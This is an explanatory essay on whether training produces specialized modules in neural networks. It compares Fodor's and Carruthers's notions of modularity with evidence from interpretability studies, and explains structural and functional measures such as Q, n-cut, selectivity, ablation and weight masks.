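# Whether training produces specialized internal modules in neural networks

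## What a module is in a mind or a trained network

A module is a part of a mind or a network that does a distinct job and that someone could damage or change largely without affecting the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which was about human minds, made the term prominent in cognitive science. Researchers now also ask whether parts of an artificial neural network come to do separate jobs when engineers train the network as a whole. The answer depends a good deal on the definition of a module, which has loosened since 1983.

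### Networks and how they learn

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero). The output is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to other units.

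Training adjusts the weights. Engineers first choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short on a set of examples. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, how a slight change would alter the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

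The procedure repeats this step a very large number of times and never assigns a job to a unit. If a part of the network ends up with its own job, that is a by-product of many small changes, each of which reduced the loss.

Large language models are transformers trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from their lists to the current token's list. Feed-forward neurons process each token separately. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the token's list and adds another pattern to it. All the heads and neurons read from and write to the same lists, so a standard transformer starts training with no built-in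 divisions between groups of them.

"Training pressure" covers anything in the objective, data, architecture or learning process that favours one internal organization over another. A penalty on active units, for example, would be a pressure from the objective. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that language models normally lack such a penalty, whereas neural activity uses up a brain's energy. The data also exert pressure through whether two sub-problems vary independently. The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that having a limited number of weights pushes a network to reuse the same machinery for related tasks. Training pressures can therefore discourage separate parts as well as encourage them.

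### Fodor's nine marks

Fodor did not give a strict definition. He listed nine features and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. In the order in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets them out, they are:

1. Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow range of subject matter, such as colour or faces.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
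3. Limited central accessibility: the person is aware of its results but not of the steps that led to them.
4. Fast processing: roughly half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers everyday categories like "dog" and not theoretical ones like "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it occupies particular brain circuitry.
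8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage produces specific deficits, such as an inability to recognize faces.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on a typical schedule, as language does in children.

Encapsulation was the most important mark. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the visual system is evidently not using what the person knows. Encapsulation also helps to explain several other marks. A system that uses little information can finish quickly, but it can produce only shallow results. It also runs whether or not the person wants it to, because it cannot take their wishes into account.

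Fodor also used encapsulation to determine where modules stop. He held that perception and language are modular, but that the systems that settle what a person believes are not, because anything a person knows could be relevant to any belief. For example, a finding in botany might matter to astronomy. A system that needs access to everything a person knows cannot be encapsulated, so for Fodor it could not be a module.

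### Looser definitions

Defenders of massive modularity, the thesis that the whole mind is made of modules, including its systems for reasoning and planning, needed a weaker notion of a module. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers starts from the everyday sense of the word, an "isolable functional sub-component", and gives the example of a hi-fi system whose parts can be bought separately. The tape deck works without the CD player, and the owner can replace one part without changing the others. A function of the mind need not be a module even in this weaker sense. Personal memory, for example, might be a function that a person could not lose while keeping everything else.

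In a later book, Carruthers dropped speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation in Fodor's sense as requirements for a module, and then domain specificity, automatic operation and exclusive use of a brain region. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this left two requirements, that the system can break down separately and that its inner workings are hidden from other systems. His account also kept a weak form of encapsulation, in which a module may use some outside information but not all of it.

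The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban go further in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) and define modules by functional specialization alone. For them, a module is a mechanism that natural selection shaped to process certain inputs in a certain way, and researchers have to find out case by case whether it is also fast, automatic or encapsulated. They prefer to ask what inputs a system accepts and what it does with them, rather than whether it "is or is not" modular.

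This definition is weak because it is hard to refute. Nearly every working part of a brain contributes something, so if any contribution counts as a function, a single neuron is a module and massive modularity is true by default. Barrett and Kurzban can answer that by function they mean what evolution selected a mechanism to do, not just any causal role. Trained networks have a rough counterpart, since a group of units has its present weights because those weights lowered the loss. But that is true of every weight that training has changed, so it doesn't distinguish modules from the rest of the network. A useful definition for networks has to require more than a function.

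### Five properties under one word

Much of the confusion comes from five properties that tend to occur together in the textbook cases:

- sparse outside connections: many links within the part, few to the rest (structural modularity);
- functional specialization: the part contributes much more to one kind of task than to others;
- dissociation: damage to the part impairs one ability and leaves others largely intact;
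- encapsulation: the part cannot draw on information held elsewhere while it works;
- inaccessibility: the rest of the system cannot inspect the part's intermediate steps.

None of them guarantees the others. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two densely wired groups of 25 units. Each group saw one handwritten digit. The right answer depended on both digits, but the groups needed to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even, which should have favored specialization. Yet each group specialized only weakly in its own digit, on three different measures, even with about nine in ten of the possible links between the groups missing. Strong specialization appeared only when almost no links remained. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural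 Networks*, found something similar when they added a loss term that rewarded separate clusters. The clusters formed, and the circuits inside them were smaller, but the networks showed no more task specialization than before.

Specialization also occurs without sparse connections. Han and colleagues identified the feed-forward neurons that matter most for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in six large language models. The four sets overlapped little, although they were largely in the same layers and all the neurons in a layer receive the same list of numbers. Specialization doesn't require encapsulation either. Barrett and Kurzban use an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, an internet search engine, which performs one specialized task but can draw on the whole internet.

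Dissociation without specialization is the combination most likely to mislead, because damage is the standard test for modules. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early Atari games console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped exactly one game. These transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and the other two did not. A neuroscientist might nevertheless conclude that one of them was specialized for Donkey Kong. The test showed which transistors each game needed to start, but three games are too few, and too complex, to reveal what a transistor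 does.

A general-purpose computer with no network connection is encapsulated, because it can use only its own files, but it isn't specialized, because it can run any program. It need not be inaccessible either, since a monitor can display every step of the computation without feeding anything back in. Speech perception provides the reverse case. When a cough replaces the first sound of "\*eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. They are unaware of the steps involved, so the process is inaccessible, but it seems to use the meaning of the sentence. A defender of encapsulation could say that the language system used only its own dictionary, but that reply works when a single word fits the gap, and here several do.

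Whether a system is encapsulated also depends on where one draws its boundary. In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips say "ga" report hearing "da". Hearing therefore seems not to be encapsulated from vision, unless speech perception is one system that takes both sound and lip movements as its normal inputs. The same problem arises in a transformer, where nobody has marked off the parts in advance.

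### Three hard cases

Barrett and Kurzban use bodily organs such as the heart and liver as a model for mental modules. The heart is clearly specialized, but every tissue depends on its output, and nerves and hormones constantly adjust its rate. It fails the dissociation test because all abilities are lost together when it stops, just as they would be if the body lost a general resource like oxygen. It passes the test in Carruthers's hi-fi example, because a surgeon can replace it and leave the other organs as they were. A part of a network could likewise be easy to upgrade even if the network could not work without it.

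The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds strongly to faces, and researchers once thought it was dedicated to them. It also responds to cars and birds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in reviewing the evidence against strict localization. On a strict reading of Fodor's seventh mark, this counts against a face module. Barrett and Kurzban reply by distinguishing the inputs a mechanism evolved to handle from the wider set that triggers it. A face mechanism might respond to a car whose front looks enough like a face. The region may also have a broader function, such as telling apart similar members of a familiar category, in which case it would still be specialized but misnamed.

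A region can respond to faces without helping to recognize them, so its responses alone cannot show that it is a module for face recognition. A better test is whether damaging the region impairs recognition of faces but not of cars and birds. Damage could be selective in this way even when tasks share neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) makes this point with networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, silencing the units most associated with each of two unrelated tasks produced no selective damage, but removing certain combinations of activity across units did. As a simplified example, suppose one task depends on the sum of two units' activations and another on their difference. Silencing either unit harms both tasks, but removing the sum while keeping the difference disables only the first. A part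 of a network can therefore be a direction in its activity as well as a group of units.

The last example compares two calculators in one casing with a single calculator whose functions share an adder. Networks of both kinds exist. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, with different input and output units for each pair. The networks learned two adders, although one would have been enough. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell to 20% in a simple feed-forward network and 2% in a recurrent one, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94% and 100%, respectively.

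By contrast, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same 28 feed-forward neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. Asked what month comes six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Part of the evidence is that the model's answer changed when researchers forced the output of these neurons to other values, though Goodfire concedes that this took signals many times stronger than normal and calls its account incomplete.

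An engineer would probably call the shared adder the more modular design, since it reuses one component. Yet the duplicate adders dissociate, almost completely in the recurrent network and less cleanly in the feed-forward one, while damage to the shared adder should harm both sums and months. The conflict disappears if Llama's adder is described as a candidate module for addition, rather than for arithmetic homework or calendars. Reasoning about months could still fail separately if damage hit the step that turns 14 into February. Carruthers allows modules to share components, so cutting a link can disable one module while the shared component survives. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar pattern in multitask networks studied by Laura Driscoll, where deleting a cluster of units affected only the tasks that relied on that cluster's computation.

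### The sense used from here on

From here on, "module" means a part that contributes much more to one kind of task than to others (specialization) and whose damage impairs that kind of task while leaving others largely intact (dissociation). A double dissociation, in which damage to a second part has the reverse effect, is better evidence, and Saha and colleagues call it the gold standard in neuroscience. Requiring both properties excludes the Donkey Kong transistor, which shows only dissociation, and the heart, which shows only specialization. Under this definition, modularity is a matter of degree, and modules can share components.

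Specialization and dissociation do not imply encapsulation, inaccessibility or sparse outside connections, so a claim that depends on one of these properties needs separate evidence for it. Sealing off a dangerous skill from the rest of a system's knowledge depends on encapsulation. Whether a system can report on its own workings depends on inaccessibility. A plan to cut out or redesign one part without tracing its effects elsewhere assumes sparse outside connections.

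## The massive modularity argument and whether it applies to trained networks

Defenders of massive modularity rely mostly on general arguments because, according to *Massive Modularity* (Villena, 2023), the data have not settled whether the systems for reasoning and planning are modular. These arguments start from how natural selection works or from what a computer can do in a limited time. They might give reason to expect modules in a trained network before anyone looks inside it, if gradient descent shares the features of natural selection that the arguments rely on.

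### The argument from design

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Carruthers's argument from design as follows:

1. Evolution constructs biological systems step by step.
2. A complex system can arise in this way only if it is a hierarchy of parts that work independently and that evolution can modify separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. Therefore, the human mind is probably modular throughout.

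The controversial premise is that complex systems need parts that can be modified separately. If every part of an organism affected every other, a mutation that improved one ability would usually damage several more. Carruthers points out that we don't expect one organ to do the work of both the heart and the liver, or a general-purpose sense organ to replace the eyes, ears and nose. He argues that distinct mental functions, such as estimating numbers and working out what other people think, should likewise have distinct mechanisms.

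In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, the philosophers Woodward and Cowie object that evolution cannot modify every trait separately. Skin colour can change while the rest of the organism stays much the same, but the number of lungs cannot, because it depends on genes that also control the body's left-right symmetry. Parts of the brain may be more like lungs, since across species, brain structures change in size with the whole brain, each at its own stable rate. Selection might therefore be unable to enlarge the region for one ability without enlarging the regions for others.

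*Massive Modularity and Brain Evolution* (2022) defends massive modularity against this objection from brain-size evidence. The evidence concerns volume, but two regions that grow together could still be wired differently.

Woodward and Cowie also point out that selection usually adapts old parts to new uses. Feathers, for example, first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Carruthers accepts this and expects many modules to be inelegant assemblies of older parts, some of them shared between modules. In *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, Ritchie and Carruthers argue that his thesis allows for the kinds of sharing that the data support. But the more parts two modules share, the less freely evolution can modify one without changing the other, and separate modification was the reason for expecting modules.

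Schulz (2008), in *Structural flaws*, objects to inferring that the mind is modular from the claim that modularity would be a good design. A modular mind isn't necessarily the best kind, and even if it were, that alone wouldn't show that it evolved. Carruthers can reply that his conclusion is only probable, and Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, notes that cells, organs and even bee colonies consist of parts whose loss leaves the others at least partly working. Schulz thinks this weaker version of the argument supports too weak a kind of modularity. That seems right, because the biological examples support dissociable parts but give no reason to think those parts are closed off from one another's information.

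### Specialists against generalists

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue for massive modularity on grounds of efficiency. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, reconstructs their argument from their own statements. The argument concerns adaptive problems, meaning problems that recurred during evolution and whose solution helped organisms reproduce.

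1. When two adaptive problems need different solutions, one general solution will be worse than two specialized ones.
2. Specialized mental mechanisms will therefore outperform general ones, and selection will favour them.
3. Human ancestors had to solve a great many adaptive problems, such as finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and noticing when others cheated them.
4. Therefore, the human mind probably contains many specialized mechanisms.

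The argument for the first premise is that a general mechanism has to compromise between tasks, while a specialized one can be fast and reliable at a single task. Woodward and Cowie reply that the better option depends on the environment. Early humans lived through unstable climates and changing social conditions, which would have favoured quick learning over fixed specialist skills.

Carruthers's best answer is that most of the modules he has in mind are themselves learning systems. A desert ant, for instance, has a specialized system that works out the direction and distance of food from its nest, and what the system learns changes with every trip. He adds that a single general learner would have to either do its tasks one at a time, which would cause delays, or do many at once, which he thinks would require a modular organization anyway.

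Showing that a mechanism would work better doesn't show that it evolved, because selection can only choose among the variants that exist. Schulz identified the same weakness in the argument from design. Villena adds that massive modularity and a single all-purpose device are not the only options, so showing that one is worse doesn't establish the other.

Adaptive problems are also hard to count. Choosing a mate could be one problem or dozens, such as judging health, age and kindness, and each of these divides further. Without a principled way to count the problems, one cannot say how many mechanisms to expect.

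Cosmides and Tooby also make a stronger claim, that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved at all. One reason they give is that different domains have different kinds of mistakes, such as letting others cheat you in cooperation or choosing a close relative in mating. They think no general standard of error tracks reproductive success across all domains, so a general learner would have no reliable way to identify its mistakes and correct them.

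Another reason is that some useful rules are invisible within one lifetime. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

cost to the helper < relatedness × benefit to the relative

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so natural selection favors helping a sibling when the help adds more than twice as much to the sibling's reproduction as it takes from the helper's. But people cannot tell from anything they observe whether they have helped a sibling too much or too little.

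### The library model

Samuels's main objection is that a specialized solution could be specialized knowledge rather than a specialized mechanism. In what he calls the library model, a few general mechanisms do the reasoning, using many innate bodies of knowledge about particular subjects, such as physical objects, plants or other people's minds. Unlike a module, which processes information, a body of knowledge consists of representations that can be true or false, and it does nothing until some mechanism uses it.

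The library model allows for modules in perception and language, but not throughout the systems for reasoning. It also meets both of Cosmides and Tooby's requirements, because a general mechanism could come with innate knowledge of what counts as a mistake in each domain and roughly how much to help relatives.

Evidence from damage does not easily distinguish between the two views. Samuels discusses tests of whether someone understands that other people can have false beliefs. In one, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the participant has to say where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds pass. Many adolescents and adults with autism have considerable difficulty, even when their IQ is in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely pass, although their average IQ is in the 50s or 60s.

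The contrast between autism and Williams syndrome could mean that either a module for understanding minds or a body of knowledge about minds is impaired in autism and intact in Williams syndrome. Carruthers objected that if a general mechanism had to use that knowledge, people with low general ability should fail tests of understanding minds. Samuels answered that people with Williams syndrome retain some general ability and do fail the harder tests. Either a partly damaged module or a weakened general reasoner with an intact body of knowledge would explain this.

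The ambiguity is worse in a language model, because the same weights store facts and determine how the model processes text. Suppose ablating a group of neurons ruins a model's ability to program in Python but leaves its other abilities intact. The neurons may have carried out a step that only programming needs, such as tracking the value of a variable. Or they may have supplied the names of Python's functions to mechanisms that the model also uses for recipes and legal contracts. In both cases the neurons are specialized and removing them has a selective effect, so they would count as a module in the sense used here, but only in the first case would the model have a mechanism specific to programming.

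Llama's arithmetic, described earlier, looks more like a library, because it uses the same adder for sums and for calculations with months, and only the calculations with months require knowledge of the calendar.

In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers treats these views as two ends of a range, since a module could contain both its own knowledge and its own processor. He thinks modules include processors because of the argument from tractability, so his reply to Samuels depends on whether that argument works.

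### Tractability and Fodor's objection

A computation is tractable if a system can finish it with the time, memory and energy that it has. Carruthers gives an example of one that is not. Suppose that someone wanted to check whether 138 beliefs were consistent by going through every combination of true and false. There are 2^138 combinations, or about 350,000 trillion trillion trillion. Even if each took only as long as light takes to cross a proton, 20 billion years would not be enough. The argument for modularity is:

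1. Mental processes are computations.
2. These computations must be tractable.
3. A computation is tractable only if the system that performs it cannot access some of the information held elsewhere in the mind.
4. Therefore, the mind consists entirely of systems with restricted access.
5. Therefore, the mind is probably modular throughout.

In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Samuels rejects the premise that tractability requires restricted access. He argues that tractability depends on how much information a system uses rather than how much it could reach, just as a reader with access to a whole library doesn't have to open every book. The argument's final step is also doubtful, since a system with restricted access need not be specialized or dissociable.

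Carruthers accepts that research on simple heuristics undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least on the usual philosophical understanding of a module. This research describes rules of thumb that work with very little information. For example, people who are guessing which of two German cities is larger, and recognize only one, can choose the one they recognize. Carruthers keeps the thesis by revising the usual understanding of a module.

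Fodor also thought that reasoning with access to everything was hard to compute, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He described how people settle their beliefs as isotropic and Quinean. It is isotropic because anything a person knows could be relevant to any question. In the nineteenth century, for example, estimates of the sun's age mattered to whether evolution had had enough time. It is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well the evidence supports a belief depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Two explanations may fit an observation equally well, but one might require giving up many other beliefs, which examining each explanation by itself would not reveal.

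Both features require wide access to what the person believes, so Fodor denied that the systems that settle beliefs are modules. He thought this was bad news for psychology because nobody knew how to explain such systems computationally.

Carruthers's main reply relies on his weaker form of encapsulation, which bars a system from some outside information but not all of it. A module for judging people's motives might consult memories of their past behaviour but not knowledge of chemistry. This blocks Fodor's argument, but only by weakening the notion of a module. On Villena's account of Carruthers's view, the notion is weaker still, because no fixed body of information is off limits and the system just stops searching before it has consulted most of what is available. Such a system is hard to tell apart from a general mechanism that searches efficiently, which is what Samuels proposed.

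Carruthers also denies that scientific reasoning, the source of Fodor's examples, is a good model for ordinary thought. *On Fodor's Problem* makes the same point, noting that an individual thinks in private, often without outside help, and over seconds or minutes, while science can take centuries. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but Fodor's argument requires only that people often draw on very different kinds of knowledge to make up their minds, even if everyday thought is less wide-ranging than science.

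Woodward and Cowie show why a wholly modular mind would have trouble combining information from different modules. Someone deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger may have to draw on many of them. A fixed hierarchy of modules would be too rigid for the variety of decisions people face. But a module that could weigh the results of all the others would be the general reasoner that massive modularity was supposed to replace.

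Carruthers suggests that the language system combines information from different modules. Young children who lose their bearings in a rectangular room use the room's shape to search for a hidden object and ignore a brightly coloured wall. Adults use both the shape and the colour, unless they have to repeat speech aloud at the same time. Repeating a complex rhythm does not have this effect. These results suggest that language helps people combine spatial information with other kinds, but they do not show that it coordinates thought in general.

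Another proposal, from Barrett, is that modules post their results in a shared workspace. Each module responds only to the results that fit it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. This means no central system has to send information to the right place. The lists of numbers that a transformer's neurons share are somewhat similar to this workspace.

### Natural selection and gradient descent compared

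Training, like evolution, proceeds by many small changes. But natural selection works on random mutations, so if a mutation improves one ability and harms another, the harm remains until another mutation repairs it. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so a single step can improve one part of a network and compensate for the effects elsewhere.

A short calculation shows what difference this makes. Suppose that a network learns tasks A and B together and that the total loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses. Let **a** be the list of slopes of A's loss, one for each weight, and let **b** be the same for B. For a small step:

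change in A's loss ≈ −step size × (**a**·**a** + **a**·**b**)

change in total loss ≈ −step size × (**a** + **b**)·(**a** + **b**)

The dot in **a**·**b** means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. This term measures how learning B affects A. A negative value means learning B interferes with A, and it is zero if the tasks use entirely different weights.

But the dot product of two tasks' slopes can also be zero when the tasks share every weight. With two weights, for example, the slopes **a** = (1, 1) and **b** = (1, −1) give 1 − 1 = 0. However entangled the tasks are, a small enough step lowers their total loss unless the two lists of slopes cancel exactly. The slopes are exact only for the examples used in that step, but they are far more informative than a random mutation.

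Networks also lack genes. Woodward and Cowie cite estimates from the early 2000s of 30,000 to 70,000 human genes, compared with about 100 trillion connections in the brain. Evolution therefore cannot set each connection separately, and a change to one gene may affect many traits as the brain develops. Gradient descent does set each weight separately. This removes the obstacle that lung number illustrates, but also most of the reason to think that complex systems need separable parts. Of the three arguments for massive modularity, the argument from design is weakened the most when applied to training.

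Some of it returns when engineers train a finished model further on new data. If those data include only task B, the step no longer contains **a**, and A's loss changes by about −step size × **a**·**b**. Nothing then corrects any damage to A. Separate parts would be useful here, but that doesn't mean the original training produced them, since its loss did not measure how easily the network could be modified later. Schulz's objection applies again, and is stronger here than in biology, where selection over many generations might favour lineages that adapt more easily.

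### What remains of the other arguments

A narrower form of Cosmides and Tooby's argument applies to trained networks, because their first premise holds for solutions that conflict, but not for all solutions that differ. When two tasks require opposite changes to the same weights, those changes largely cancel out. Training then has to make progress by changing other weights, including any that only one of the tasks uses, and this can lead to separate parts. Tasks that differ without conflicting don't create this pressure, and having a limited number of weights favours sharing.

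Critics of the argument also said that nobody knows exactly what evolution was optimizing in the human mind, whereas engineers know the loss a network is trained on. But two networks with the same outputs have the same prediction loss whatever their internal organization, so the loss favours modules only if they help the network reach better outputs. Results from the small networks described earlier were mixed, since some learned duplicate adders while others specialized only weakly.

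The stronger claim, that a purely general learner could not succeed, does not apply to trained networks. A language model is first trained on every subject with the same measure of error, which is how well it predicts the next token. Later training often adds different measures for different tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests, but the model already has a wide range of abilities by then.

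Carruthers made a related claim that children could not learn language without an innate, specially structured system. Language models learn grammar without any built-in grammar, which shows that general learning can work. But they train on far more words than a child hears, so their success doesn't show that children learn this way.

The tractability argument is weak when applied to transformers. A transformer's design fixes how much computation it performs on a text of a given length. Each attention head compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that number, whereas adding a single belief to the consistency check doubles the work. So a transformer can use the whole text and still finish, whether or not training has produced modules inside it. Finishing doesn't guarantee a correct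 answer. A model can't check all its knowledge for consistency either, so it has to rely on shortcuts. But as Samuels argued, a shortcut only requires using information selectively.

Carruthers also used the experience of AI researchers to connect tractability with modules. In 2004 he wrote that the successes of neural networks with distributed representations were mostly limited to pattern recognition, and a few years later that nearly everyone in AI had settled on modular designs. Since then, transformers trained end to end have learned to write programs and hold conversations, so the history of AI no longer supports his premise. These systems may still have modules, though, because a network with no divisions at the start of training could have developed them by the end.

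Human development suggests how that might happen. Woodward and Cowie describe evidence that newborns look preferentially at face-like patterns, and suggest that the resulting experience may gradually build circuits that behave like a module for recognizing faces. In people born blind, brain areas that normally process vision come to process touch, including the touch used to read Braille. Statistical patterns in experience can evidently shape what a brain region does without a gene for each function. Training a network on data may resemble this process more than it resembles natural selection.

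### What to look for inside a network

Each view leads to different expectations about a trained network:

| View | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from design | Separable parts in any complex network | Capable networks whose parts cannot change separately |
| Specialist argument, limited to conflicting tasks | Separate parts where tasks conflict, and shared parts elsewhere | Strongly conflicting tasks that keep sharing units despite spare capacity |
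| Tractability argument | Reasoning parts that cannot access much of the available information | Reasoning parts that can use information of any kind |
| Fodor's view | Specialized parts for handling words, but none for reasoning | Damage that impairs only one kind of reasoning |
| Library model | Separate bodies of knowledge and shared procedures | Procedures that work for only one subject, even with all the facts supplied |

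Fodor's expectation about reasoning comes from his view that if every process could draw on all the available information, the brain areas involved would be largely interchangeable. The language models described earlier cast doubt on this, because largely separate neurons mattered for formal, physical and social reasoning even though those neurons had access to the same information.

Those neurons might still hold knowledge about their subjects rather than carry out different kinds of reasoning. To find out, one could ablate them and then put the relevant facts in the prompt. For social reasoning, the prompt could state what each character in a story has seen and explain that people act on what they believe. If performance recovered, the neurons had probably supplied knowledge. If the model could repeat the facts but still not draw the conclusion, they had more likely carried out part of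 the reasoning. A recovery would be harder to interpret if the added facts made the question so easy that the model no longer needed to reason about people.

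## Measuring modules by connections and by function

Researchers can look for modules in a network's connections or in what its parts do. Connections are easier to measure because researchers need only a map of them and don't have to decide in advance which tasks matter. But parts with separate connections may not have separate functions, and vice versa, so researchers need to measure both.

### The Q score

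The most common score for structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside each group with the number that chance would put there:

Q = sum over groups of [l/L − (d/2L)²]

L is the number of connections in the whole network and l is the number inside the group. The group's total degree, d, is the number of connection ends attached to its units. Every connection has two ends, so the group has a fraction d/2L of all the ends. If someone cut every connection and rejoined the ends at random, a fraction of about (d/2L)² of the connections would fall entirely inside the group.

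For example, two triangles joined by one edge have seven connections, three of them inside each triangle. Two corners of each triangle have two connections and the third has three, so d is 7.

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36

Q depends on the grouping as well as the network. Putting all six corners in one group gives a Q of 0, and moving one end of the joining edge into the other triangle's group gives 0.12. Researchers therefore usually search for the grouping with the highest Q. The method in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Q the most, stopping when no merger would raise it. Such a search usually finds a positive Q even in a random network, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

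### Clusterability in trained networks

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used a different measure, the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, it divides the weight of the connections that leave the group by the weight of all the connections attached to its units, ignoring the signs of the weights and counting connections inside the group twice. The n-cut is the sum of these ratios, and a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. For the two triangles, it is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

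Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability that a randomly chosen connection leaves its group. To choose the connection, we pick a group at random and then pick one of its connection ends, with stronger connections more likely to be picked. For the triangles, the probability is one in seven.

Uneven weights alone can make a network clusterable, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Most of their networks classified small images, such as handwritten digits. Some were trained with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights, or with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives the chance that a connection leaves its group, calculated from their average n-cuts for 12 groups.

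| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 84% | 85% |
| The same, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| The same, pruned, with a penalty on the size of weights (L1) | 84% | 23% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 65% | 68% |

The difference in the first three rows is small but consistent, since every network was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers, including VGG-16, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 copies. The result reversed for networks trained with an L1 penalty and for small convolutional networks, and it disappeared when the researchers looked for two groups instead of 12. Even where training made networks more clusterable, most of the connection weight crossed between groups. An earlier paper,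 *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Other experiments by Filan and colleagues tested where the clusters came from. Networks that trained on random images with random labels, but failed to learn them, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the researchers cut the number of images to 3,000, networks without dropout memorized them all and became about as clusterable as networks that had learned to recognize digits. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning and not just from gradient descent. But random labels have no meaningful sub-tasks, so clusters can form without any obvious division of labour.

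The loss also seems to depend little on clustering. The researchers strengthened the initial weights within ten arbitrary groups and weakened those between them. After training and pruning, the chance that a connection left its group was 48% instead of 74%, and accuracy on digits was practically the same.

### Selectivity and ablation

Functional measures start from what units do. The simplest is selectivity, which compares a unit's activity on different tasks. One version compares how much the activity varies within each task:

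selectivity = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A unit that is active only in task A scores 1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. Saha and colleagues applied this score to two of their eleven cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose units used softplus, a smooth function with no negative outputs, 74% of units were specialized for one of the tasks, compared with 30% in networks that used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

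Selectivity is only a correlation, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in a review of methods that neuroscience and AI research share. It cannot show that a unit contributes to a task, just as the fusiform face area's responses alone cannot show that the area does. Ablation tests the contribution directly, but it can miss a part that has a backup, because removing only one of the two changes nothing. Testing every unit in a large model is slow, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching. They also have to choose which units to remove, which is easy in a network with a few hundred units but hard when the relevant part could be any combination of millions of weights.

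### Weight masks and reuse

Csordás and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction, by choosing a task and searching for the weights that it needs. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network normally, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score that sets its probability of being kept, initially 90%.
3. Train only the scores, on one task, with a penalty for keeping weights.
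4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half and set the rest to zero.

The mask can only keep or remove a weight. If it could also rescale weights, it might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. The researchers then invert the mask, removing every weight the first task used, to test whether other tasks need those weights. They mask weights rather than units because two computations can pass through the same unit using different weights.

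A mask can still find a well-performing sub-network that training did not produce. Béna and Goodman (*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, 2021) used masks in an early version of their specialization experiment, and noted that masks can pick out such sub-networks even in networks with random weights. They checked that masks worked substantially better on trained networks, a sensible control for any study of this kind.

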